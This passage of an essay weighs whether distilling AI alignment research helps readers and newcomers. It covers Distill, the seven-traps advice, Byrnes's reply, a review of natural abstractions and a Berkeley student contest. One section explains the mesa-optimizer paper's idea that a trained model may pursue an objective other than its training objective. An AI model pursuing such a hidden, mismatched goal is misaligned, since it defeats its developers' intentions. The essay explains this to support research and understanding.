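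People can also share the work of checking a published explanation. If 100 readers each spend 15 minutes checking a private AI summary against the source, that takes 25 hours in total. An expert might check one public explanation in two hours, and any reader who finds a mistake can correct it for everyone. This only works if an expert agrees to check it and readers trust the result.

### The case for building more

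Hamidah Oderinwale of the Topos Institute draws the opposite conclusion from the growing volume of papers and wants more explanations that other people can reuse. Oderinwale's example is Distill's interactive guide to t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data on a flat chart. A paper that uses t-SNE may report the settings that produced a meaningful picture without explaining why the authors chose them, but the guide lets readers explore how the method behaves.

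Oderinwale would like authors to be able to embed a guide like this in their own papers, much as programmers reuse code. A guide reused this way could justify far more work than a single post. Suppose an interactive diagram takes 200 hours to build and saves each reader ten minutes. It would need 1,200 readers to save as much time as it took to build, so it wouldn't be worth making for one paper with 300 readers. If ten papers with 300 readers each used it, it would save 500 hours.

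Getting started is difficult. Each Distill article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualisation expert, and Oderinwale acknowledges that the collection of reusable explanations doesn't exist yet. Distill's code was already public, but the journal never made its methods easy enough for many others to copy. Papers are still usually published as PDFs, which can't hold this kind of interactive material.

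Oderinwale also suggests relying on volunteers, as Wikipedia does, and letting readers comment on an explanation so that its authors can improve it. But people may not take part. Most papers on alphaXiv, a website where anyone can comment on research papers, have no comments. Academics also have little reason to help, because the usual measures of their output don't include explanations.

Oderinwale proposes persuading funders by recording how long readers spend on an explanation and whether they understand the subject better afterwards. These records would also replace the guess that each reader of Kwa's post saved an hour.

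## Does distilling replace original thinking or lead to it?

Even if a distillation saves readers no time, it may have taught its writer something, as Shimi apparently thought most distillations on LessWrong had. But newcomers can also learn by working on their own ideas, and the remaining criticism is that distilling replaces this work.

Distilling is less risky for a beginner than original research, because if the source is wrong, the mistake is its author's. It also produces something to show a training programme or a funder after a few days' work, while a few days spent failing to solve a problem may not. A beginner who wants to look useful therefore has good reason to keep writing summaries, and could do so for months without finding out whether they have ideas worth pursuing.

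The other worry is that a newcomer who distills a theory before trying the problem alone may never notice other ways to think about the problem. To explain a theory well, a writer has to think in its terms for days.

### Advice to beginners

A beginner's guide posted on the EA Forum in 2022 recommended writing as a way to learn, but suggested that newcomers write up their own ideas before distilling other people's. Its author, a former data scientist, had spent only about 75 hours on first steps in the field, about three times as long as Kwa's distillation took, and thought more experienced people had probably written better guides.

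The guide supports the charge less than it might seem. The author's stated reason was that newcomers should avoid writing bad distillations, which is a point about quality. The author also recommended that people who had finished a course both distill and write about their own ideas.

A post about seven traps for new alignment researchers came closer. Its authors, who apparently included Akash Wasil, who chose the suggested reading for the Berkeley contest, told newcomers not to put off proposing ideas until they had read the literature. Some ideas come more easily before reading other people's framings, which are hard to ignore afterwards. They also saw newcomers take up a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help to solve alignment. They suggested attempting the whole problem instead, by proposing a solution, working out how it fails, patching it and repeating.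 The solutions would probably be bad, but the newcomer would learn which obstacles kept coming back.

Distilling is not itself one of the seven traps, and newcomers can absorb a framing without writing anything. One former SERI MATS participant finished the programme believing that language models were unlikely to be dangerous without a lot of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. They said so in a public talk to people learning about alignment. They later decided this was wrong, and partly blamed ideas circulating at the time.

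A commenter on the seven traps doubted the advice itself. The commenter argued that useful innovations in new fields have come from people with a wide and deep education, which takes years, and that hurrying newcomers past that education might just produce people who resemble the existing researchers.

### Byrnes's reply

In a comment on Wentworth's call, someone who was apparently the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes questioned whether distilling and original research were separate activities. The commenter argued that researchers, like distillers, read things that confuse them and gradually become less confused, but don't always write up how they came to understand. Someone working out how to explain a paper may also find a mistake in it, or discover that the whole paper is wrong, and the commenter counted that as original research.

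Byrnes had started this way, spending a few months on unoriginal explanations after deciding to learn about the field. A more recent project had taken much of the previous five months, and Byrnes wrote of it, "I learned more through writing those things than anyone else will by reading them."

This is a good answer to the complaint that distillers don't practise research skills, provided they check the argument they are explaining, because someone who only rewords an argument is unlikely to find a mistake in it. It answers the complaint about framing less well, since a distiller can check every step of an argument and still accept its assumptions.

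Another commenter defended distilling because they thought that many aspiring alignment researchers wouldn't be good enough to do very effective research, and that many of them might achieve more by distilling. If these people distilled instead, little valuable research would be lost. But beginners can hardly know whether they belong to this group until they have tried some research.

### How "optimization daemons" became inner alignment

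One of the field's best-known papers began with newcomers trying to make sense of an idea they had heard from others. Evan Hubinger was an undergraduate when he attended a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. People there were talking about "optimization daemons" and worried that a model trained for an objective might not really be trying to achieve it. Hubinger and some other participants decided to dig into the problem, as he recalled in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). An interviewer on another podcast, The Inside View, remembered them writing the paper in 2018.

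In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues replaced the old "daemon" framing, which they considered potentially misleading, with "mesa-optimizers". The word "daemon" had come out of discussions about humans and evolution, and it made the problem sound too human. Mesa-optimizers are trained models that search through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because it doesn't search for ways to do that.

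They then split the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what the developers want. Inner alignment means making sure the model's own objective matches the training objective. Suppose developers train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. The agent gets the same reward whether it has learned to look for doors or for red things. The developers find out which it has learned only when they put it in a maze with a blue door and a separate red object.

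On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Hubinger said the group had set out to define a lot of things and create a lot of terminology. He also explained why they defined an optimizer by what happens inside it. Two models can behave identically in training and differently afterwards, so researchers have to ask which kind of internal process training favours, and that is much harder to answer with a definition based only on behaviour.

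The commenter who told Jacob that the paper was itself a distillation was partly right, but the paper was also original research. It helped Hubinger's career by leading to a chance to work with Paul Christiano and then to an internship at OpenAI.

The paper's success also illustrates the worry about framing. The list of seven traps gives inner and outer alignment as an example of a framing that newcomers accept too easily. The Berkeley organisers recommended the paper to students as a source to distill. A student who distilled it would have practised using its terms, whereas Hubinger's group had learned by replacing the terms they found. The organisers also recommended three debates about how to think about inner and outer alignment, which would have shown a student who chose them that the framing was open to question.

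### A review of natural abstractions

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long distillation and critique of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. An abstraction is a simple summary of a complicated system. For example, an engineer can predict what a computer chip will do from the voltages at various points, without tracking every electron. Wentworth's hypothesis is that many different minds, including people and AI systems, learn similar abstractions. If AI systems share human concepts, those concepts should be easier to find inside them.

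Wentworth had developed the idea over several years of posts, mostly stating the mathematics informally. The reviewers separated the main claims from one another, wrote out formal proofs of two theorems, and found several gaps.

One gap concerns how to describe a system. Wentworth defines natural abstractions partly through redundant information, which is information that several parts of a system share. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. If we describe them by their two positions, knowing one position gives us information about the other, so there is redundant information. If we instead describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the redundancy disappears. Physicists use both descriptions, so it isn't clear which one the theory should start from.

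Another gap is that the theorems only cover what happens at infinite distance. Most useful abstractions matter only at shorter distances, so the theorems don't directly apply to them. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. The reviewers also worried that there had still been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a plan to test the hypothesis.

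Wentworth accepted much of this. He agreed about infinite distance and admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" when he wrote that one claim was basically proven. He disagreed about the particles, arguing that the physical structure of the universe strongly favours some descriptions over others. One reviewer was sceptical, because a centre of mass seemed reasonable to use. Wentworth also defended his informal style and the lack of major experiments, saying he wanted to find the right answers quickly and could worry about defensible proofs later. He has since conceded that extending the theory to finite distances was harder than he expected.

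The review also made public an error in a proof that Wentworth had mentioned in a 2022 update on his plans. He told the reviewers privately that the proof was wrong, and that he now thought there was an 80% chance that the statement it was meant to prove was false. A newcomer who only summarised the update would have repeated the error.

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research group working on alignment theory, called it "a great review" but added the criticism that a theory about what all minds learn should look more closely at the process of learning. One of the reviewers later said they were proud of the review but less sure that it had been useful. They had wanted to correct some junior researchers' overly optimistic view of Wentworth's progress, but people were now discussing natural abstractions much less. But another reader kept returning to the review to explain the hypothesis to others.

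### Could newcomers have written these?

Newcomers did help to write them. Hubinger was still an undergraduate, and Lang worked on the review as a participant in SERI MATS.

But they had much more help than most beginners. Scott Garrabrant, who created finite factored sets, was one of Hubinger's four co-authors, and they thanked 14 people for feedback, including Christiano. Chan, Lang and Jenner checked their understanding with Wentworth in person and showed him a draft. They also knew enough mathematics to prove results Wentworth had only sketched.

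These two cases are well known because they went well. They show that distilling can lead to research, but a beginner with a reading list and nobody to ask is much more likely to produce a summary than original research.

### The student contest

The organisers of the Berkeley contest wanted some original thinking from every student who entered. *Calling for Student Submissions* required a new example or application of the research as well as a clearer explanation of it. Students could also propose their own solution to the problem the research addressed.

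The 48 entries came from students at 26 universities. Five judges, all of whom worked on alignment, scored them, with two judges per entry. The rubric covered depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. Judges also gave a rating out of ten independent of the rubric, and could add points for strengths the rubric didn't cover. Because some judges were stricter than others, the organiser divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25.

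Both judges rated 19 of the entries above average, and the organiser chose most of the winners by ranking these. The 17 prizes totalled $9,000. Besides the advertised first and second prizes of $2,500 and $1,250, the organiser awarded six of $500 and nine of $250. One of the $500 prizes resulted from an error in the record of scores.

"Above average" compares the entries only with one another. If each judge rated about half of the 48 entries above average, two judges who scored at random would have about 12 picks in common, and two who always agreed would have 24. The actual overlap was 19, which suggests that the judges agreed fairly well about which entries were better. But they could have agreed just as well if all the entries had been useless to readers, or all excellent.

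The judges also couldn't easily tell whether an explanation would help a beginner, because they already worked in the field, though they were better able to catch mistakes. A commenter on the announcement had worried about entries that seemed good but contained subtle misunderstandings, and the organiser had promised at least one judge who worked full-time in alignment. The evidence from readers is slight. The organiser, who hadn't studied computer science, found the entries helpful, and a couple of other people said the same.

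The organiser's case for the contest rested mainly on finding talent. The organiser spent 60 to 80 hours on it and other people spent about 70, for a total of 130 to 150 hours, or about three hours per entry. The organiser thought this was worthwhile if it led a few more people to careers in AI safety. There were some promising signs:

- Most of the Berkeley entries came from students who had never been involved with the group, and one of them won $500.
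- People asked for the winners' details so that they could invite them to events.
- Wentworth judged that the overall winner, Adam Khoja, was at about the right level for SERI MATS.
- Another $500 winner was apparently the Callum McDougall who went on to lead the distillation practicum with Hallgren.

Three hours per entry is not much time to spend on finding people like this. But Khoja may have been just as capable before entering, so the result doesn't show that distilling teaches people to do research. To test that, the organisers could have asked half the students to write up their own ideas and compared how the two groups did a year later.

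### Learning without publishing

If a distillation mainly helps its writer or a recruiter, most of that benefit doesn't depend on publishing it. One commenter on the contest thought duplicate distillations were still valuable because they got students thinking and identified promising candidates. Both benefits are possible even if only the judges read the distillations.

A commenter on Wentworth's call gave a more personal reason for keeping distillations private. They had asked an online forum for academics about a plan to rewrite a textbook chapter on ageing in livelier language, with full credit to its author. Several people called this plagiarism, some even after the commenter explained that it was for a blog, not a journal. Another commenter thought a sentence at the top saying whose work it summarised would almost always be enough. That seems right for LessWrong, where researchers ask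 for distillations, but a student hoping for an academic career may want to be more careful.

Nobody corrects private notes, so a beginner can misunderstand a paper, write ten clear pages about it and feel that they have mastered it. Publishing the notes doesn't reliably solve this, since several of the 2022 distillations got hardly any comments. A mentor who reads two pages of notes and asks a few questions will probably find more of the mistakes, and can also ask what the newcomer thinks the paper gets wrong. The seven traps post reports that talking was usually about ten times better than posting comments.

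Many newcomers have no mentor, but they can exchange notes with someone reading the same paper, or send its author one specific question. If the notes reveal an error or a better example, the newcomer can publish just that. It will be shorter than a full distillation and give readers who already know the paper a reason to open it.
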